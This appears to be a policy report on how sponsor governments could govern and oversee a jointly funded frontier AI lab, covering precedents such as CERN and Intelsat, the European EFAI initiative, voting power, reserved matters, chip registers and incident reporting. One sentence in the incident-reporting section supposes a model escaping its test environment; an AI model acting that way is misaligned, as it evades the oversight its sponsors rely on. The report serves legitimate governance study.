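# How Governments Could Oversee a Frontier AI Project They Fund Together

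## What a jointly funded AI project is, and who has proposed or started one

A jointly funded AI project, or *shared project*, is a single organisation that several governments fund to build a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, build today's frontier systems. Some governments want a public alternative because they fear depending on foreign suppliers, and some researchers want one because they think the technology is too dangerous to leave to competing firms. No shared project has yet trained a frontier system. The closest existing example of a shared project is a European research lab that seven countries launched in December 2026.

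A *sponsor state* is a government that helps pay for a shared project and has a say in running it. The *host state* is the country where the staff or the computers are located. It will usually be a sponsor too, but unlike the other sponsors, it has police and courts with direct authority over the site. The project produces a file containing a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. These are computed in a *training run*, which keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *residual risk* is the danger that remains after the project has taken every agreed precaution. There is always some, and sponsors accept it on behalf of their citizens when they pay.

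### What governments have built together before

Member states jointly fund CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that built the Large Hadron Collider and a series of smaller accelerators before it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says they do so because accelerators became too expensive for research groups, then for universities, and then for small European countries.

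ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Union covers the largest share of the cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover the rest. The members provide much of their contribution as finished components instead of money. The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built the International Space Station, a crewed laboratory in orbit, and each paid mainly for the parts it supplied.

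Intelsat began in 1964 and set up the first global satellite communications network. Its members contributed capital roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and the United States held the largest stake. The research organisation Forethought has proposed it as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI would mainly serve commerce, as satellites did, and only secondarily science or war.

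### Six proposals for AI

The most radical plan is for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. The signatory states would forbid everyone else any training run above a set amount of computing. The paper suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken. The facility would begin with models no stronger than existing ones and build stronger ones only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

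Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also wants one project far ahead of the rest, but would get there by recruiting companies and countries. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a civilian collaboration that starts small and adds members over time. It would first build chips and data centres that can withstand the most capable thieves, then agree on a plan for keeping very capable systems safe, and only then scale up. If members pooled their know-how before this security was in place, reckless outsiders would probably get hold of it. Once the project had a long lead, its managers could slow down when safety required it.

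Two plans put the United States in charge. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, with the computers in the United States. The US government would probably make the decisions and consult the others, who could complain or leave. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a similar plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in which other countries have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the fuller account, which its author describes as closer to work in progress than to a finished plan.

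The remaining two proposals are concerned more with dependence than with danger. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford's AI governance institute, addresses what it calls "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing but too little of either to keep up alone. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent.

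| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Prevent catastrophe from advanced AI | Open to all countries, by treaty | Banned above a computing ceiling |
| Brundage | Secure and safe civilian AI, with benefits for everyone | A growing group of countries and companies | Join, or fall far behind |
| US-led partnership, Belfield | Share costs, keep a clear lead, reduce misuse | US, allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia, companies | Fold into the project in a later phase |
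| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Lower catastrophic risk than a US-only project | A US-led group of democracies, with benefits for outsiders | Shut out, at least for a time |
| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues | Trustworthy general-purpose AI built in Europe | EU and associated states, UK, Switzerland, Canada; a lower tier for others | Carry on |
| Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | Independence from American and Chinese suppliers | Middle-sized powers | Carry on |

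Whether a project is exclusive, shown in the last column, matters a good deal for oversight. An exclusive project faces no pressure from competitors to rush, but outsiders have no comparable system to check it against, and no rival project can limit the damage from a mistake. Managers of a project with competitors can always tell the sponsors that another month of safety testing means losing ground. Exclusivity is also the hardest arrangement to achieve politically. MAGIC would need the US and Chinese governments to shut down competing work at their own companies. Belfield ranks an allied project above corporate and national ones on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both on feasibility.

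Belfield also considered a project of American allies without the United States, but thought it second best. The allies make the essential chip-making machines and most of the advanced chips, but those in East Asia rely on the United States for their defence. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a project as their main plan. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone who left such a country for a job in California. They also concede that the computing power would, in practice, come from American chips. Their fallback argument, that even a model somewhat behind the best would give members bargaining power and guaranteed access, is more persuasive.

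### The European lab of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the French president's office in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit lab for research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year for five years (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the lab's legal form. The lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's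 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

If the private pledge counts towards the starting sum, as it seems to, companies supply most of the cash and governments mostly supply machines. The governments' share of the project then depends on how the partners price an hour of computing. At an illustrative €2 an hour, the public contribution would be worth €1 billion over five years, more than the companies' pledge, but at €1 an hour it would be worth less.

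EFAI's hundred million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or roughly half the 24,000 chips in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer. On H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a year's allowance would provide around 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is seven times the computing used to train GPT-4 and slightly above 10²⁶, which Belfield in 2024 treated as more than anyone had yet attempted. EFAI could therefore match the largest training runs of about 2024 if it used a full year's computing on one model. Petropoulos and colleagues asked for about thirty times EFAI's starting budget.

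EFAI's founders describe a lab that practises open science and looks beyond large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, rather than copying the leading companies. In *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that early priorities included AI that acts on its own, AI for physical machines, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment behaves. EFAI's apparent forerunner, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative", had aimed more directly at the frontier. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026.

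EFAI is therefore only partly a shared project, because it does not currently aim to train a frontier general-purpose model. It does have several sponsors, one organisation and a common pool of computing, and its founders must settle who votes, who audits and who may see what. If open science came to include publishing model weights, the sponsors would have little left to guard and could not take back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

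### Why a collider is easier to oversee

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN and ITER keep control of their technology by concentrating it. Nobody else has machines of that size, and they are too large to steal. An AI project also concentrates its chips, but the finished model's weights fit on a few storage drives, so a single theft gives the thief what the sponsors spent billions on. The research institute RAND grades the protection of weights from level 1 to level 5. Belfield found in 2024 that no company had yet reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, let alone the higher levels needed to keep out hostile states.

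More sponsors probably mean more people with access to the project. Belfield writes that American officials are haunted by the case of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. But several other atomic spies were American, so keeping foreigners out would not have solved the problem.

The product also has military uses. A frontier model that writes commercial software can look for weaknesses in another country's networks. CERN, ITER and the space station could admit rival states because their work was mainly scientific. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison. The United States leads that programme, and allies buy into one of three tiers, which determine how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. Partners in a project like that want an advantage over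 outsiders and perhaps over one another. A sponsor that asks for more detail about a model may be overseeing the project, collecting intelligence, or both.

Sponsors also cannot know in advance what their money will buy. Engineers choose a collider's energy when they design it, but nobody can tell from a model's plans what it will be able to do. Developers often find out only after training, and sometimes after release, so regulators have used the amount of computing as a rough proxy for danger. Sponsors have to make new decisions whenever test results come in, rather than approve a specification at the start and check delivery at the end.

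A large training run takes only months, so a governing body that meets twice a year could miss one entirely. International organisations move more slowly. EFAI, for example, had neither a location nor a leader in February 2026, launched in December, and should begin work in spring 2027.

Frontier training is easier for overseers to detect and count than most dangerous activities, because it uses enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and relies on a handful of suppliers. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this advantage will shrink as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

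### A lab or an inspectorate

Some people who want governments involved would rather they set up an inspectorate than build AI themselves. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate could cover every developer, would cost far less than a lab, and would not add another competitor to the race. Its task might also be easier than that of the nuclear inspectors. Belfield reckons that it could focus on five to ten companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Governments could deny advanced chips to any country that refused inspection.

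Hausenloy and colleagues reply that many inspection schemes test a model after its developer has built it, but a system may become dangerous during training. They argue that overseers therefore need to watch throughout training and be able to abort it, which requires all the work to happen in one central facility.

The first half of this argument seems right, but the second does not follow. Governments could address the point about timing without a lab of their own, by giving an inspector a live view of a company's training run and the legal power to halt it. Belfield describes some of the tools: a risk assessment before each run, perhaps official approval, regular reports of chip use, and coded queries to randomly chosen chips, which reveal whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing.

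A country that inspects a foreign company's model still depends on that company for permission to use it, and Abecassis and colleagues want to escape that dependence. Inspection also does not create the long lead that Brundage hopes to use to improve safety. The case for a joint lab depends on those two aims. Belfield favors having both a joint lab and an inspection body, which seems sounder because a lab inspected only by its own sponsors has no independent judge.

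Governments have also begun to take up the inspectorate idea. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a call that only raised the possibility of an international oversight body for AI. The Commission backed EFAI ten weeks later, so it now supports both approaches.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that companies, rather than a government lab, go on developing AI under government rules and with stronger corporate governance. They would open share ownership to investors around the world, who would be protected against expropriation. Bostrom's reasons are mainly practical: share ownership already exists, anyone with money can join, and the arrangement could be in place even if very capable AI arrives before diplomats could finish a treaty. It looks weak as a means of oversight, because a foreign government with 3 percent of the shares would collect dividends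 and vote at the annual meeting, but the company's home state would keep the power to enter the data centre and stop a run.

### An example with five sponsors

To illustrate the problems of oversight, suppose that five states, A to E, fund a shared project with 100 million GPU-hours a year, the amount that EFAI's members plan to provide. The states pay unequal amounts, and the right-hand column shows the computing each would receive if it were divided in proportion to their payments.

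| Sponsor | Share of the cost | Matching GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 million |
| B | 25% | 25 million |
| C | 15% | 15 million |
| D | 12% | 12 million |
| E | 8% | 8 million |

A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million GPU-hours. The project could do four such runs a year and have some computing left for experiments and tests. A could do one from its own share, and B's share would be barely enough for one. C, D and E could not do one individually, even though together they pay more than a third of the project's cost. To get a model of that size, they would have to pool their shares or rely on the common project.

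## Choosing a legal form and dividing the votes

The founders of a shared project have to settle five questions of control before it hires anyone, and each answer limits the ones after it. They choose a legal form, which determines whose courts have authority over the project and who may hold a vote. They divide the votes, and they set the majority that each kind of decision needs. They list the *reserved matters*, which managers may not decide without a vote of the *council*, the body in which the sponsor states vote. Finally, they agree on how to appoint and remove a director. Founders tend to bargain most over vote shares because these are easy to compare, but the list of reserved matters probably affects control more, since a sponsor's votes count only on questions that reach the council.

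### The legal form

Governments created CERN and ITER by treaty as new international organisations. Such an organisation employs its own staff, owns its own equipment and has immunity from most lawsuits in the host state, so no single sponsor can easily take it over by legal means. The drawback is that setting one up takes a long time. ITER's members signed their agreement in November 2006, after about five years of formal negotiation, and it took effect eleven months later.

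The space station partners created no organisation, so a partner unhappy with the management has no common director to dismiss. Under their 1998 agreement, each partner owns the parts it supplies, and the space agencies settle the details in memoranda with NASA, the American agency.

Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and left daily management to COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose. According to Forethought's history, the United States quickly got terms that favoured it in exchange for a promise to renegotiate them later.

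According to the Élysée announcement, EFAI's founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a form that the EU created in 2022 for digital projects run by several member states. At least three states must apply, and the European Commission must approve. The Commission explains that the founding states write the governance rules. The EU decision that created the form, published on EUR-Lex, sets only minimum requirements. Every EDIC needs an assembly of members with full decision-making power, including over the budget, and a director whom the assembly appoints. A state gets a vote only if it contributes money or something else of value. Companies and non-EU countries may join if the statutes allow it, but EU member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others pay. Schwarz Digits and AMD could therefore supply most of EFAI's cash without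 being able to outvote the governments. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but can veto decisions about work that centrally managed EU programmes pay for.

The host state's law matters more in an EDIC than in a treaty organisation. It fills the gaps that EU law leaves and determines which courts hear disputes, including those between members. Each member is liable for the consortium's debts only up to its own contribution, unless the statutes set a higher limit. That cap is reasonable for a software library, but a frontier lab's model might help someone attack a power grid. The cap would keep the sponsors' financial losses far below the damage they had allowed, so they have less reason to supervise the lab closely.

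As of early December 2026, EFAI's founders do not appear to have published any statutes, so outsiders do not know the vote shares, the majorities needed for decisions, whether the companies will be members, or how the assembly could dismiss a director. A photo caption in Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) identifies Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of EFAI's advisory committee.

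Approval may not fill these gaps. The Commission has to publish only the parts of the statutes that cover the name and seat, duration and winding-up, liability, and the host state's tax declaration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025), which set up an EDIC for open-source software and other digital commons, includes an extract that leaves the decision to close the consortium to a vote under Article 13 of the statutes, but the extract omits Article 13. Because assemblies must publish their decisions within 15 days, the public could learn what EFAI's assembly had decided without knowing how large a majority it had needed. The founders could avoid this by publishing the statutes in full.

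They may have little time to negotiate the contents. The digital commons consortium applied on 8 July 2025 and was approved on 29 October. It had a director by April 2026, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). At the same pace, an application filed on EFAI's launch day would be approved in late March 2027, just before the lab should start work.

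For their much larger lab, Petropoulos and colleagues prefer another EU legal form, the Joint Undertaking, which the EU itself sets up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They commissioned a legal comparison and concluded that this form combines accountability with enough freedom to act like a start-up. It would probably also give the Commission a stronger position than it has in an EDIC, where it has a seat but no vote.

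### How earlier projects divided the votes

| Project | Votes | Ordinary decisions | Harder decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One per state | Simple majority | Two-thirds of all members to appoint or dismiss the Director-General; unanimity to admit a new member |
| ITER | Weighted by contribution | Consensus, failing which a weighted vote | Unanimity on the Director-General and the overall budget, among others; host's consent on safety and licensing |
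| Space station | No weighted votes | Consensus among the agencies | NASA's chair may decide if consensus does not come in time |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Weighted by expected use; US 60.1% | Majority of votes | US plus 12.5 points on 14 matters; 8.5 points on some of them after 60 days |
| EDIC | Left to the statutes | Left to the statutes | Left to the statutes; Commission veto on EU-funded work |

CERN's rule is the most generous to small states. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the budget and has the same single vote as members that pay less than one percent. Large payers can accept this because CERN publishes its results and no country can use a particle collision against another. They probably could not accept it for a frontier model. With equal votes, sponsors C, D and E in the example could together decide what happens to the system, even though A and B pay 65 percent of its cost.

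Another CERN practice transfers better to an AI project. Each state sends two delegates to the council, by custom one government official and one scientist. The scientist can judge whether the director's account of a technical problem makes sense, which an official from a finance ministry usually can't. An AI council would need such scientists even more, but would have trouble finding ones without ties to AI companies.

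ITER's treaty gives the host, which for this purpose is the EU, a right of consent on health, safety, licensing and environmental questions. This makes sense for a reactor, since an accident would mainly hurt people nearby. The host of an AI project has no such claim to a special say on safety, because a stolen or badly behaved model could do as much harm in the other sponsor states.

When votes depend on contributions, whoever decides how to measure contributions influences how the votes are divided. Intelsat's founders estimated each country's future use from its telephone traffic, counting domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres as well as international ones. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico therefore raised the American share. A shared AI project would face the same problem if sponsors could lend chips instead of paying cash, because the price assigned to a GPU-hour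 would determine how many votes they got for doing so. The project's founders should set that price, and a procedure for revising it, before anyone knows which sponsors the next revision will favour.

### What a share of the votes is worth

A state with 8 percent of the votes may have more or less than 8 percent of the influence. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes the result. To calculate it, an analyst lists every possible group of members that could vote yes. Five sponsors can form 32 such groups, including the empty one. In each group that wins, the analyst identifies the critical members, those without whom the group would lose. A member's index is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all members.

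Under a simple majority of the weighted votes, A is critical 12 times, B, C and D 4 times each, and E never. Every group that wins with E would also win without it. A and E together have only 48 percent of the votes, and so do B, C and E. E pays 8 percent of the cost but has no power. C has as much power as B, though its share of the cost is ten percentage points smaller.

| Sponsor | Share of cost and votes | Power, simple majority | Power, two-thirds majority | Power, simple majority plus three of five states |
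|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| B | 25% | 16.7% | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| C | 15% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| D | 12% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| E | 8% | 0% | 4.8% | 11.1% |

A two-thirds rule brings each sponsor's voting power closer to its share of the funding, but it also gives A a veto, because the other four have only 60 percent between them. E has a small share of power only because A and B need its votes to reach two-thirds without another sponsor. If B's contribution rose by two percentage points and E's fell by two, A and B would reach 67 percent by themselves and E's power would drop back to zero. Founders should therefore recalculate the index whenever contributions change or a new sponsor joins.

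The rule in the last column requires the support of a minimum number of states as well as a simple majority of the weighted votes. This gives E a real say and removes A's veto, since B, C and D can pass a decision without A. It is the fairest of the three rules to the smaller sponsors, but A, which pays 40 percent, may refuse to sign an agreement that includes it.

The index is seriously limited because it treats every group of yes-voters as equally likely. If D depends on A for its defence and always votes with it, their combined 52 percent decides every ordinary question. The index also does not capture who writes the proposals or who understands them.

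### Why many sponsors control a director less well than one

Political scientists call a government that delegates a task the *principal* and the organisation that carries it out the *agent*. Agents know more about the work than their principals and have aims of their own, such as larger budgets or scientific fame. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) calls independent action that the principal does not want "agency slack", including doing less work than promised and shifting policy towards the agent's own preferences.

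A single principal can change an agent's instructions when it notices the agent departing from its wishes, but a council must first agree that something is wrong and then agree on what to do instead. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, traced this problem at the World Bank, where some member governments wanted loans to do less environmental damage. Bank staff changed little while the members were divided. Real reform came after the US Congress threatened to withhold money and enough governments agreed on what they wanted.

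The five-sponsor example shows how much discretion the director gains when sponsors disagree. Suppose the director chooses how many months to test a new model, and the council can overrule the choice. A wants two months, B three, C four, D five and E six. Under a simple majority, the council can overrule any choice except three months. If the director picks anything shorter, B, C, D and E have 60 percent of the votes and can lengthen it. If the director picks anything longer, A and B have 65 percent and can shorten it. Neither group is large enough when the council needs two-thirds to overrule, so the director can choose anything from two months to four. If overruling requires unanimity, the director can choose anything from two months to six.

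Requiring a large majority therefore protects small sponsors from A, but it also protects the director from all the sponsors. The solution is to change what happens when the council cannot agree. If the director may release a model unless two-thirds object, a divided council cannot stop the release. Requiring two-thirds to approve the release instead would mean that the director cannot go ahead while the council is divided.

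Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish a collective principal, whose members give one joint instruction, from multiple principals, who each have their own contract with the same agent. A shared AI project can easily slide from the first into the second. For example, one government might lend a supercomputer on its own terms, while the host state issues permits and a company pays for a research team. The director then answers to each of them separately and can justify a decision to one by saying that another insisted on it. Requiring every such agreement to go before the council would limit this but add paperwork.

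A single principal controls its director well, but it isn't the better choice overall, because no one inside the project controls the principal. Partly for this reason, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project run by the United States alone, since each country in a coalition will fear losing power to the others and will demand checks. This seems right, and it means that sponsors accept a somewhat less obedient director in return for protection from one another.

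### Reserved matters and the director

Lists of reserved matters usually protect the members' money and the founding text. The *Statutes of the CLARIN ERIC*, which govern a European network for language data under a related EU legal form, are typical. Members decide by a simple majority of the votes cast, except on matters such as amending the statutes, changing the annual fee after the first five years, and closing the organisation. A similar list for an AI project would give its sponsors firm control over the annual fee but no control over the model.

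Forethought's list comes closer to what is necessary. Its "major decisions" include which company to hire as developer, limits on the values and loyalties that developers may train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights. They also include handing intellectual property to a private company, excluding would-be members, judging which outside countries are in good standing, and amending the treaty. The list omits the budget and the start of a large training run. The plan also leaves "deploy" undefined. Using a model only inside the project, to do AI research, could be the riskiest use of all, but a manager could argue that it does not count as deployment.

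The following arrangement for the five sponsors is one way to close those gaps. The size at which a training run requires a vote would have to change as the technology does.

| Decision | Majority | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run above an agreed size | Two-thirds of votes | No run |
| Put a new model to work inside the project | Two-thirds of votes | The model stays in testing |
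| Offer a model to users, or release its weights | Two-thirds of votes and four of five states | No release |
| Adopt the annual budget | Simple majority plus three of five states | Last year's budget continues, with no new large run |
| Appoint the director | Two-thirds of votes | A deputy runs routine work only |
| Dismiss the director | Simple majority plus three of five states | The director serves out a fixed term |

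The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Each failed vote leaves the project in the safer of the two positions, though it slows the work somewhat. Repairs to a faulty model and other urgent protective steps should not be on the list, because delaying them would do harm.

CERN's treaty requires a two-thirds majority of members both to appoint a Director-General and to dismiss one. Copying this rule with weighted votes would be a mistake, because in the example the other four sponsors cannot reach two-thirds without A. A director with A's support could not be dismissed, and would soon start consulting A first. A lower threshold for dismissal solves this but creates a smaller problem, since a director who is easy to dismiss may give in to sponsors who want a model released early. A fixed term, which CERN also uses, helps in either case because the sponsors can let a poor director's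 term run out.

### Does a 52 percent share leave anyone else in control?

Forethought's plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the world's chip industry depends on. Ownership shares determine the votes:

| Holder | Share |
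|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own | 10%, half split equally and half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages; companies get no votes |

A board of governors represents the countries that have put in more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 percent and would not be represented on the board.

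Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The main reason offered for giving the United States a majority share is feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and if it rejects an international project, it would probably dominate development anyway. A majority share also lets it decide quickly. In return for accepting some limits, it would get foreign researchers, help with the costs, and a first claim on scarce chips. Its allies would join because otherwise they would have no say at all. These are good reasons to expect the United States to sign, but they don't show whether the other members would control anything afterwards.

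On ordinary decisions, the other members' votes could not change the outcome. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to pass or block any of these decisions alone, so the Banzhaf index gives it 100 percent of the power. Ordinary decisions seem to include the budget, the timing of training runs and the level of security. They also seem to include whether other members may train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations, for which the draft treaty requires permission. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on safe scaling, but an ordinary majority would presumably apply it from day to day.

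At first, the voting rules seem to constrain the United States on major decisions. It needs almost 15 points from others, and all eight allies together have exactly 15. It also needs five of those eight to reach two-thirds of the founders, so any four can block a release. The allies cannot force a release because the United States has a veto.

Two details of the drafting could undo this. The main plan includes a test of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty attached to it requires only two-thirds of the votes. The plan also doesn't specify how to count shares that are unsold or that companies own without a vote. Forethought probably intends the United States to have 52 percent of the votes at all times. But if only shares that carry votes count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, before the first outside sale. It could then reach two-thirds of the votes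 alone, just when the project chooses its developer and writes its first rules for the AI. If the 10 percent set aside for cooperating outsiders also carried no votes, the American share would be 78 percent. A treaty could fix both problems in two sentences, by setting the American vote at 52 percent however many shares have been sold and by restoring the founders' test.

Intelsat, the model for the plan, gave allies more say in one respect, because the fourteen decisions on which the United States needed their votes included the budget, contracts and launches. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. For these decisions it first needed 12.5 points from other members, which required at least some European support. If the members still disagreed about the budget, contracts or a launch after 60 days, 8.5 points were enough. Canada, Australia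 and Japan together had exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. This is a sensible way to handle deadlock over a satellite, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to release an AI model, because the lead state could get its way by waiting two months.

America's allies in Intelsat also gained from renegotiating its terms. From 1973, new agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent and gave every state one vote in an assembly, and by 1979 COMSAT had lost its role as manager. Forethought's treaty would likewise be interim, with final terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The Intelsat precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States still needed its partners' consent after the network was built. A satellite network was of little use without foreign ground stations, whereas a state that hosts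 half the computers of a finished AGI project might need its partners much less. The plan tries to guard against this by giving the founders a share of physical control over the weights and data centres, and those provisions may well restrain the United States more than the voting rules do.

The other proposals avoid a dominant state but specify fewer details. Petropoulos and colleagues put a board of member representatives in charge and add two independent expert boards. One checks that the work serves the lab's mission, and the other advises on building and deploying larger systems. Both give their views in public, but the member countries make the final decisions. This would help a council that lacks technical knowledge, and a director would find it awkward to ignore published advice, but it does not help when members understand the advice and disagree about it.

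Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify a council or voting rule for MAGIC, or say who would judge whether one generation of models was safe enough for work on the next to begin. Choosing who decides would be the hardest part of the negotiation, because the leading members might include the United States and China. Either country could halt the world's only advanced AI programme if it could veto a finding that a model was safe, but without a veto, each would have to let other countries overrule it on a matter of national survival.

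### How failure appears

Deadlock is the easiest failure to see. The council postpones the same item from one meeting to the next, and the project runs on last year's budget. This is more likely under unanimity or any other rule that lets a single sponsor block a decision. The danger depends on what the project may do without a decision. A project that needs approval for its next training run will sit idle and waste money, whereas one that may continue until the council objects will keep training under instructions the sponsors no longer support.

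Informal control by a lead state is harder to detect, because the votes look normal. Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that powerful states often accept formal rules that favour weaker members, then use informal influence to get their way when something important is at stake. His main case was American influence at the International Monetary Fund. In an AI project, the signs would include senior staff on loan from one government and proposals that reach one government weeks before the others. At Intelsat the problem was visible, because COMSAT, the company that managed the system, also cast the votes of the largest sponsor, the United States, on the governing committee.

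In the third kind of failure, the council approves whatever the director brings. Most of Intelsat's early decisions were unanimous, as Forethought notes, but we can't tell from the vote counts why members agreed. The United States may have compromised before each vote, in which case the supermajority rules worked without anyone invoking them, or the allies may have gone along because they expected to lose.

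Other records show how often the council changed or rejected a proposal, how many days delegates had to read the papers, and whether the vote came before or after the work began. The timing of the vote is the most informative of these for AI, because training runs are so short. EFAI's assembly will have to publish its decisions. If it also published the director's original proposal and the date delegates received it, outsiders could see whether the members had changed anything.

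## Monitoring the project's computers and daily work

A council can vote on a training run beforehand only if someone tells it in time, and it can enforce the vote only if it can find out afterwards what the computers did. Both depend on the project's daily records. Computers can produce most of these records automatically, but ensuring that the records match the work the chips actually did is much harder.

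### The routine

The project first needs a register of its chips, listing each one's serial number, location and owner, and the dates when it arrived, moved or broke down. Belfield proposes an international register of this kind for advanced chips, followed by random audits. Someone other than the seller or the operator should count the chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate hearing in December 2026 at which Elizabeth Warren challenged Nvidia's chief executive over an earlier statement about Megaspeed, a company at the centre of allegations that Nvidia chips were reaching China. He had said he had counted every chip shipped there. A shared project could check such a claim quickly. Its 11,400 chips would typically sit eight to a server, and two inspectors could scan the roughly 1,400 servers in a few days.

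The register is harder to keep if the project borrows time on national supercomputers, as EFAI seems likely to do. The project and a university may then use the same chip on different days, so the register has to list each chip and the hours when the project uses it.

The project should also keep a log of its work. For each large training run, the log should list the purpose, code, data, chips, start and end times, the weights the run began with and the weights it produced. Supercomputer centres already record the chips and hours for every job because they charge users for them, but the project would have to add the rest.

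Managers should also give notice before a large run starts, early enough for delegates to read the plan and vote. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of planned runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities. If a notice gives only the size of a run, the council learns very little about whether to allow it.

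Once a run is under way, the sponsors need regular reports, and quarterly reports alone are too slow for runs that last 90 days. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a project run by the US government alone, would also require a report whenever effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) rises by a set amount or any ability on an agreed list appears. In September 2025, OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling of effective computing, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Applied to reports, as a project's effective computing grew from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI's rule would produce six, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. The doubling rule seems the best choice for a new project, because its sponsors have no experience of how quickly its models improve.

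The project needs a separate deadline for reporting incidents. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill of 2026, gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Three of the bill's four definitions of an incident don't require any harm to have occurred. This makes sense for AI, because sponsors would want to know that a model had escaped from its test environment before it damaged anything.

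Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a full written account of an incident, but a thief can copy weights in much less time, so the project could also require a short alert within an hour or two. Both deadlines should run from when any member of staff first suspects an incident. If they run only from when managers confirm one, managers can delay the deadlines by delaying the investigation.

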